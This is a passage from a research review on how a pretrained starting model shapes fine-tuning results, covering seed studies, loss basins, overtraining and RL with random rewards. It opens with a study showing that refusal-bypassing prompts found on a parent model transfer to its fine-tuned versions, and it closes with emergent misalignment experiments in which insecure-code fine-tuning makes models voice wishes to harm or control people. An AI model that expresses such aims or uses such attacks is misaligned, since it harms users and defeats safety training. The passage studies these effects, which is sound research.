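Fine-tuned models can also inherit safety failures from their pretrained parent. *One Leak Away* (2025) looked for prompts that make pretrained language models produce answers they should refuse, then tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each model. Prompts found on a model's own parent worked significantly better than those found on unrelated pretrained models. Fine-tuning a public model therefore carries a risk even if the developer keeps the new weights private, because anyone can search the parent for such prompts.

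The paper suggests that the shared weakness lies in internal features that pretraining formed and fine-tuning preserved. The comparison does not isolate those features, because a parent and child also share an architecture and usually a tokenizer, and an unrelated model may differ in both. A model with the parent's architecture but separately pretrained weights would be a better control.

Family trees of models from a single base avoid this problem because all the members share an architecture. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* used 25 such trees to study a harmless inherited trait. Fine-tuning on a task makes a model give higher probability to that task's training answers, and the model's descendants inherit the increase even when they train on other tasks. The method picked the correct parent 74% of the time using only these probabilities, compared with 13%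 to 17% for guessing. The child had therefore inherited something specific to the parent's training through the weights. The paper did not test whether safety weaknesses are inherited in the same way.

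## Repeated fine-tuning from one checkpoint

A fine-tuned model can inherit a great deal from its starting checkpoint. To test how firmly the checkpoint determines the result, researchers fine-tune it many times on the same data, changing only the random seed or adding a tiny amount of noise to the weights. Larger differences between the finished models mean that the checkpoint and the data together determine less of the result.

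### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a new output layer.

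On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs and wrong on the same 526.

The team then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. By that shortcut, "the nurse thanked the driver" would imply "the driver thanked the nurse". On pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%, while guessing would score 50%. On simple swaps of subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. The seed had little effect on some other results. The copies scored fairly alike in the other five of the six main HANS categories, and none got more than 4% of the reversed passive sentences right.

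Small differences between seeds can come from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that with unlimited test questions, these figures would be 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's spread therefore came from which questions were in the test set, and picking its best 15% of seeds on one test set gained only 0.09 points on another. The larger model's runs did differ in quality, so the importance of the seed also depends on the checkpoint. Test-set noise of this size can't explain a 50-point range on HANS.

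### Loss barriers and basins

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many separate low points that fit the training data about equally well, and that small accidents decide which one a run reaches. The loss barrier is a way to test whether two models sit in separate low regions. It mixes their weights θ_A and θ_B in every proportion α and compares the loss L of the mixture with the losses of the two models:

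B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

If the two models have losses of 0.4 and 0.5 and their equal mixture has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is at least 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. When the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly connected, and researchers usually say they share a loss basin.

Two models can behave identically and still have a barrier between them. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output 1 for the input 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit, and they give the same output for every input. But their midpoint, (0, 0), always outputs 0, so the squared error there and the barrier are both 1. Reordering the units of a larger network can have the same effect.

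Two models in one basin can also behave differently. The linear model from the theory section was fitted to the input (1, 1) with target 2, and its weights ended at (1, 1) or (2.5, −0.5) depending on where they started. The weights of any mixture of these two solutions add up to 2, so the barrier between them is zero. But on the new input (1, −1), the two solutions predict 0 and 3. Only experiments can show whether real networks that share a basin behave similarly.

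### How early the basin is settled

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when in training an image network settles into one basin. They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They called the copied checkpoint stable if error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between the two finished networks' weights.

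| Network | Training images | Share of training completed before copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the researchers copied the networks before any training, the mixtures did no better than random guessing for every network except LeNet. Copies of a later checkpoint have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. They therefore repeated the test on the two CIFAR-10 networks, training every pair of copies for a full-length run, and found the same barriers.

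Neyshabur and colleagues then extended the finding to transfer learning. Their image networks shared a basin when they started from the same pretrained checkpoint, but not when they started from random weights. Later work often treats this as a general rule, which would support merging fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained start the most important factor behind strong connectivity. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) credits Neyshabur and colleagues with a theorem that all models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in its basin, but their result was an experimental finding about image networks. The same paper's proof that such models are linearly connected assumes most of its conclusion, because it takes the basin to be roughly convex.

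### Basins and generalisation strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that the rule failed on language tasks. They used McCoy and colleagues' 100 models and fine-tuned another 100 BERTs to spot duplicate questions (QQP) and 48 to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA).

Their measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. If the loss along the line goes 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, the ordinary barrier is zero because the middle is no higher than the ends. The convexity gap is 0.3 because the loss rises by 0.3 between the two dips. The team grouped the models by this measure and got two clusters for each task. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

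| Fine-tuning task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | New MNLI pairs | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| | HANS pairs with shared words | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP | New question pairs | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| | Pairs with scrambled words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Sentences from the same sources | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| | Sentences from new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter. Models in the larger cluster used grammar but assumed, as a shortcut, that a sentence implies any clause inside it. Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on pairs that expose this shortcut, so they weren't worse in every respect. For CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model, which generalised better than the other 47.

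Juneja and colleagues formed the clusters using only the loss on familiar data, but the MNLI clusters still predicted performance on HANS. The basins also seemed to trap runs. During fine-tuning on QQP, models near the middle of a cluster moved closer to its centre, though some near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster. A developer might therefore be able to tell early in fine-tuning which strategy a model will end up using.

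*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overstates the link between HANS score and basin when it describes sorting the 100 models by one or the other as essentially equivalent. HANS scores had a standard deviation of 11 points within the larger cluster and 12 points across all 100 models, so most of the spread lies inside one basin. Juneja and colleagues themselves describe the link as gradual, with models near the boundary behaving slightly more like those on the other side. They also found curved paths between the clusters along which the loss on familiar data stayed nearly constant while the loss on HANS rose and fell.

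### The butterfly effect

Runs with different seeds receive different batches from beginning to end. If they diverge, either the checkpoint was sensitive or the constant stream of differences pushed them apart. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated the two with a single disturbance:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Copy it and add a little noise to the weights of one copy.
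3. Train both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order, with computations that repeat exactly.
4. Measure the barrier between them.

Without the noise, the two copies finish with identical weights. The team added noise either in random directions or in the direction of one extra training batch, and expressed its size relative to the network's initial weights.

When a ResNet-20 learned CIFAR-10 from scratch, noise of 0.01% at the first step led to large barriers. Changing a single weight by less than the usual rounding differences between hardware runs was enough. The same noise had much less effect after 0.5% of training, and by the halfway point only noise of about 10% left a barrier. Reordering the units did not remove the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better search might have found an order that worked. Raising the learning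 rate more slowly and using a wider, shallower network each reduced the early sensitivity, but combining them did not eliminate it.

Pretrained image networks were far more stable. In ResNet-50 networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, or the reverse, noise of up to 1% added at late pretraining checkpoints produced barriers of at most 0.01. The checkpoint determined which basin the copies ended in, but they still reached different solutions within it, and the size of the noise hardly affected how far apart they were. For networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the final distance between the copies was 39.4 after noise of 0.001% and 40.4 after noise of 1%.

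For language, Kwok and colleagues used MultiBERT, a set of BERT reproductions with saved intermediate checkpoints. They fine-tuned from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps on five tasks. On QNLI and RTE, which both test what follows from a text, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. It also gave the most accurate models, scoring 91% on QNLI compared with 89% and 84% from the earlier checkpoints, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the instability. The team also compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model that writes text, from 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. On school mathematics problems, later checkpoints again led to higher barriers.

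Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pretraining overfits a model to its pretraining data and makes it brittle. They point out that the last MultiBERT checkpoint scored worse on the two tasks before any fine-tuning. But this is weak support, because the three scores on QNLI were 44%, 52% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. Each fine-tuning result is also an average of only two runs.

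### Why image and language models differ

Juneja and colleagues offer two explanations, neither directly tested, for why fine-tuned BERT models end up in different basins when image networks do not. First, an image classifier may need only local textures and curves, whereas grammar applies to a whole sentence, so the strategies of using grammar and ignoring it differ more. Second, image networks may settle into a basin early, while training is still nearly linear and the loss has roughly one low region.

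Architecture could also matter, since BERT is a Transformer and the image networks in these comparisons were not. Kwok and colleagues therefore fine-tuned four Vision Transformers on CIFAR-100. One had received a second round of training on ImageNet, and its barriers were about ten times as high as those of a same-sized model without it. So image models can become unstable too, and the amount or kind of earlier training may matter more than whether the data is images or text.

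Some language models look stable under repeated fine-tuning. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among its fine-tuned copies, though the barriers were of similar size. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Qin, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on MNLI. The fine-tuned models were well connected when the data order differed, when the team added different noise to the pretrained weights, and even when the two models trained on separate halves of the data.

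Qin and colleagues ran each comparison only three times, which is too few to rule out a second basin. If T5 runs split 88 to 12 between two basins, as BERT runs did, a random pair would fall in different basins 21% of the time, and there would be about a 50% chance that none of three pairs did. If the split were as uneven as the one on CoLA, that chance would be almost 90%.

New random weights seem to be part of the cause. When Qin and colleagues froze T5 and trained only small added modules, different random starts for these modules led to models that were poorly connected by a straight path, although a curved path of good solutions still joined them. Juneja and colleagues greatly reduced the barriers between BERTs by training the new output layer first and then the whole network. Kumar and colleagues had proposed this method to protect pretrained features. The first stage has a single best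 solution, so every run starts the second stage with nearly the same weights. Chat models usually keep their pretrained output layer, so they may avoid this source of variation unless the developer adds modules with random weights.

Evidence is mixed on whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less path-dependent. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* argues that it does, citing RoBERTa, T5 and a further test by Qin and colleagues, in which later RoBERTa checkpoints were more likely to produce connected models. The MultiBERT and OLMo results suggest the opposite. RoBERTa and BERT also differ in their training objective and settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining length. Tests that follow one model through its own checkpoints isolate it better, but their results conflict, so the effect probably depends on the model and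 the task.

Fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint generally end in the same basin for many image networks and perhaps for some language models, but this is not true of all models. Juneja and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may favour a small set of basins rather than just one.

### Different answers at the same loss

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the single-disturbance method to continued pretraining. They added noise with a nominal size of 0.00001 to a copy of a language model with 77 million weights, then trained the original and the copy on the same text for another 200 steps. When this training started from the checkpoint at step 2,000, the two models disagreed on the most likely next token 35.7% of the time and on 16.2% of benchmark answers, although their losses were almost equal. On 200 questions about everyday physics,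 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. When training started from the checkpoint at step 4,000, no answers changed.

Loss barely reflects these changes because, in many predictions, the model gives two tokens almost the same probability. A tiny shift can change which one ranks first while hardly affecting the average loss. In a generated text, one different token can then change the rest of the text. With OLMo 2 1B, the models disagreed on only 2.3% of next tokens, but about a third of their generated texts differed.

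Disturbing only the optimizer's running averages had roughly the same effect on the small model as disturbing its weights. Two checkpoints with identical weights can therefore lead to different models if the next run also loads their optimizer states. Sensitivity also varied during training. The most sensitive of the sampled checkpoints came at a different step for each of three seeds, so developers can't assume that a later checkpoint is less sensitive.

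### What seed studies cannot show

Seed studies measure how much results vary across repeated fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint. This variation provides a baseline for judging other comparisons. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the developers found that they had been reporting differences between training recipes that were smaller than this variation. Seed studies can't show what results a different checkpoint would have produced.

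In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, and the seed affected only the size of the increase. The direction of the change is therefore reliable for those models and datasets. But agreement across seeds doesn't identify the cause of a result. For example, all 100 BERT models failed on reversed passive sentences, and the cause could be the checkpoint, the MNLI data or the architecture, because all three were the same in every run.

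A wide spread of outcomes doesn't show that the checkpoint is unimportant either, because the checkpoint may determine how likely each outcome is. Of 100 runs from this BERT checkpoint, 12 ended up ignoring word order. Another checkpoint might produce 2 such runs or 50, and running more seeds from the first wouldn't reveal the difference.

McCoy and colleagues guessed that the models would vary even more if each were pretrained separately, and D'Amour and colleagues' results with separately pretrained BERTs support this guess.

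## The same fine-tuning applied to different starting models

The most direct way to measure the effect of a starting model is to keep the fine-tuning the same and change the model. This is easy with released models, because anyone can download a Llama, a Qwen and an OLMo and train all three on the same examples.

Models from different families differ in many ways at once. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen have different pretraining data, architectures and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), and often different sizes. If they respond differently to the same fine-tuning, the comparison alone doesn't show which difference between them is responsible. Some researchers avoid this problem by comparing checkpoints from a single pretraining run, or by altering one model until it responds like the other.

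### Cross-tuning and cognitive biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Many instruction-tuned language models have such biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether these biases come from pretraining or from the instruction data.

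The team used two open models with public instruction datasets. OLMo-7B is normally fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations, and Google's T5-11B on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The team fine-tuned each model on both datasets, a swap they call cross-tuning, and used three seeds, which gave 12 models. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

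They measured 32 biases with pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, for example, one prompt asks the model to choose an allocation level, and the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model has the expected bias.

The team chose T5 and OLMo because their usual instruction tuning had pushed some biases in opposite directions. Before tuning, both models scored close to zero. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32 on one test of whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem more valid. On the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, they scored 0.17 and −0.13. When the team swapped the instruction datasets, most models built on T5 stayed positive and most built on OLMo stayed negative. The signs should have reversed if the instruction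 data determined the direction.

For the full set of biases, the team treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and tested whether the points grouped better by base model or by instruction data. The silhouette score compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. The Calinski–Harabasz index is higher for better-separated groups, and the Davies–Bouldin index is lower. K-means divides the points into two compact groups without using labels.

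| Grouping | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | Davies–Bouldin | Mean distance within groups | Mean distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.07 | 3.29 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.65 | 2.65 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 2.75 | 2.04 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 2.53 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 1.33 |

Grouping by base model beats grouping by instruction data on every measure, but the groups are loose, since a silhouette of 0.104 is close to zero. The gap between the last two columns is about 0.14 for the base model and 0.05 for the instruction data, so the base mattered roughly three times as much. Both effects are small compared with the typical distance of about 1.25 between two models. A finer version of the test used 6,000 scores for individual scenarios and gave silhouettes of 0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the data. Both were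 statistically significant, so the instruction data also had an effect.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the random seed. The team averaged the biases of its three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 and compared the averages with the biases of the officially released OLMo. The correlation was only 0.49. For T5 trained on Flan, it was 0.59.

The main experiment has only two base models, and they differ in more than their pretraining data. T5 is larger and has a separate component for processing the input, which OLMo lacks. The team also trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights, instead of the full models. The adapters reproduced at least 85% of the usual gain on a knowledge test, but they may have limited how much new data could change a model, which would make the base model seem more important than it is.

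A second comparison addresses some of these objections. Itzhak and colleagues collected versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The two bases are the same size and have similar architectures, and the fine-tuned models again grouped better by base than by data. However, there were only six models, and the team had no control over their training.

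### Starting models that differ only in their seed

Yang and Park removed the differences between model families by fine-tuning only PolyPythias models, ten at each of two sizes, 160 and 410 million weights. They trained the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two of the facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones.

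This also complicates comparisons between model families. A released Llama or Qwen model usually comes from a single pretraining run, so a difference between the two could partly reflect their random seeds rather than anything typical of their families.

Fifteen of Yang and Park's small city-geometry networks generalised well after fine-tuning. Two of these were in the tenth of networks with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as a random tenth would contain. Networks whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to generalise better (correlation −0.40), perhaps because their features already suited the new task.

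### Catastrophic overtraining

Checkpoints from a single run share an architecture, a tokenizer and a seed, and differ mainly in how long they have trained. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to checkpoints of OLMo-1B. Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as one from 1.5 trillion tokens. The figures are averages over three fine-tuning runs, with the learning rate tuned separately for each checkpoint.

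In catastrophic overtraining, pretraining a model beyond some point makes it worse after fine-tuning. But when the same checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill, even as the models lost more of their other abilities.

An overtrained network changes too easily and forgets what it had learned, unlike a network that has lost plasticity. The result also agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that later OLMo-1B checkpoints were less stable under fine-tuning.

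Springer and colleagues traced the effect to what they call progressive sensitivity. They pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. At first, extra pretraining improved a model more than the noise hurt it, but eventually the damage grew faster. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Even when they chose the best learning rate for each model, long pretraining led to worse predictions of ordinary web text after four of the six fine-tuning tasks, and worse results on the task itself for two.

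They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But it also gives noise in either layer another way to affect the output, at a cost of 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. The loss after adding noise therefore changes by

(2dγ² − σ)σ

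Suppose 2dγ² is 1 and the features have strengths 3, 2 and 0.5. Learning the first feature lowers the final loss by 6 and learning the second lowers it by 2, but learning the third raises it by 0.25. Without noise, learning the third would have lowered the loss too. The team proved a similar result for fine-tuning in this network when the new task is different enough from the old one. Penalizing movement away from the checkpoint delays the harm but makes the network learn the new task less well.

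The same tests found no overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the threshold grows in proportion to model size, it would be around 17 trillion tokens for these models, but the experiments did not test this.

### Learning-rate decay as a cause

OLMo-1B's learning rate also fell during pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that this decay, not the number of tokens alone, causes the problem.

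Their argument depends on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. On a bowl-shaped loss ½sw² with sharpness s, a gradient step at learning rate η multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training leaves the region. A learning rate of 0.1 allows a sharpness of up to 20, and a rate of 0.01 allows up to 200. A lower rate therefore lets the model settle in sharper regions, where a later fine-tuning step of a given size does more damage.

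The best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate fell. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point in SmolLM3-3B. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Springer and colleagues used a similar test, so the two teams mostly agree about what changes in the model, although they disagree about the cause.

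Rofin and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. The small models from the earlier study also suggest that learning-rate decay isn't the whole explanation, because their learning rates all fell to zero and the models with longer pretraining were still more sensitive. But longer runs also spent more steps at each low rate, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of decay from that of pretraining length.

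Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion weights, some with a constant learning rate and others with decaying schedules. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data, tuning the learning rate for each. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure.

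| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmark average before | Benchmark average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 (worse) | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 (worse) | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with midtraining | +0.062 (worse) | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with midtraining | +0.102 (worse) | −2.1 | +1.1 |

In all four cases, the constant rate gave a worse base model but a better fine-tuned one. The smallest gain, 0.3 points, could easily come from the random seed, but the seed is less likely to explain gains in all four cases. Han and colleagues saw the same reversal in their weight-decay experiments.

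People who fine-tune a released model can't change how its developers pretrained it, but they can choose the fine-tuning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities than models fine-tuned to the same training loss at higher rates. They did not measure how well each model did the new task on unseen examples, so the models fine-tuned at lower rates may do worse on those examples.

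### Reasoning habits that exist before RL

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same RL training on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 30%.

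The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. They argue that Llama had little of this behaviour for RL to strengthen, since RL rewards only what a model already produces.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these habits, so the team next changed Llama. They briefly fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the habits, then repeated the RL, and Llama matched Qwen. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Solutions of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at about 30–35%, so the gain did not come from longer answers alone.

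A second intervention used continued pretraining. The team picked mathematical web pages that contained the habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning. They made a control set the same way from pages without the habits. After training on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, Llama again matched Qwen under RL, while training on the control set helped little. Since the larger Qwen rewrote both sets, its general style can't explain the difference.

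These interventions are stronger evidence than the original comparison because they kept the architecture, tokenizer, size and original pretraining the same. They show that the missing habits were enough to explain Llama's poor result on this game. When the priming examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced the other two, though RL on other tasks might strengthen different ones.

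### Random rewards

An accurate reward may not be necessary if the starting model already has the useful behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

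Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and most of the gain disappeared on a newer test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards leads the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, which limits how far one RL step can change the model. They thought clipping favoured answers that Qwen already found likely, especially code-style reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations and argues that random rewards do less harm to a more accurate model, because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. It also reports that its own training problems do not appear among the listed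 sources of Qwen2.5-Math, although the test problems could still have leaked in some other way.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2-7B, rather than comparing model families. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. One checkpoint from early in midtraining started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, with four of its eight runs reaching between 59% and 77.5%. So OLMo 2 can respond to random rewards too, but not reliably. Across the twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints had an average gain of more than 10 points.

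The same team separated the two ways a starting checkpoint can affect RL: through the answers it writes and through how its weights respond to training. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining, and saved a set of answers from each. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with identical random rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before, in % | Best run after, in % | Average gain, in points |
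|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more with the same answers and rewards, so the quality of a model's own answers can't fully explain the difference. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all of the group's average gain came from its best run, which rose by 66.5 points. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The last two rows give a more reliable comparison.

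Further tests suggest that some of the improvement comes from learning how to approach a task. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither set of prompts contained a problem, so training on them can't have taught any arithmetic. The researchers accept that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way to produce answers it could already work out.

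### Whether RL goes beyond the starting model

Correct rewards can also have very different effects on checkpoints with the same starting score. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs under the same RL. A checkpoint from early in pretraining (34 billion tokens) gained 0.4 points on average. One from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points.

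That last gain may not be a new ability. A model that solves a problem in 2.5% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. RL could turn such a rare success into the usual answer without teaching the model anything it could not do before. Researchers can test for this by giving the starting model many attempts at each problem and checking whether the trained model solves any that the starting model never does. Mao and colleagues leave this test to future work.

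How much RL helps also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, RL with correct rewards brought OLMo 2 to 97.5% on questions that combined invented facts, but to only 8.5% on arithmetic. Yang and Park cite a controlled study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that found RL adds abilities only when pretraining has left room for improvement. Together, these results suggest that RL helps most when the model already succeeds sometimes, but not almost always. The OLMo runs lasted only 500 steps, so they do not set an upper limit on what longer RL could add to a much larger model.

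### Emergent misalignment across models

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes it misbehave on subjects unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The resulting model sometimes answered ordinary questions by expressing a wish to harm or control people.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* on GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, mostly with two seeds. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, including one about how to respond to a betrayal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Subtracting the insecure-code model's score from the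 secure-code model's removes from the comparison the harm that any fine-tuning might do.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it with both seeds. The table gives the difference in points for six of the open models, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant increase in misalignment. The other six had no significant increase, although one has a result for only one seed.

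| Model | Weights, in billions | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The starting model clearly matters. All the models were trained on the same examples, but DeepSeek-V3.1's result is far above those of most other models with either seed. For the three models with a significant result on only one seed, the conclusion from a single run would have depended on which seed was used.

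It is much harder to say which property of the starting model matters. Larger models were more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the average difference. But the correlation is based on only 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, and Schreiber and Goldstein note that the two most affected models could account for it. The study included no Llama model above 70 billion weights and no model from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family above 120 billion, so the effects of family and size are hard to separate.

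The fine-tuning also wasn't quite identical, because the researchers used a standard rule to set each model's learning rate separately. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared, while the model kept 97.7% of what it had learned about writing insecure code. Some of the variation between open models might therefore come from how strongly each learning rate affected its model.

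The table includes two pairs of models matched in size and architecture. DeepSeek-V3.1 was more affected than its base version, which suggests that post-training can make a model more vulnerable. But in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair, only the base version had a significant result, and only with one seed, so the two pairs do not support a general rule about post-training.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models with the best initial alignment scores lost the most when trained on insecure code (correlation −0.60). A developer could measure these scores before fine-tuning, but they did not significantly predict the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code versions (−0.15). The better-aligned models may have lost more under any fine-tuning.

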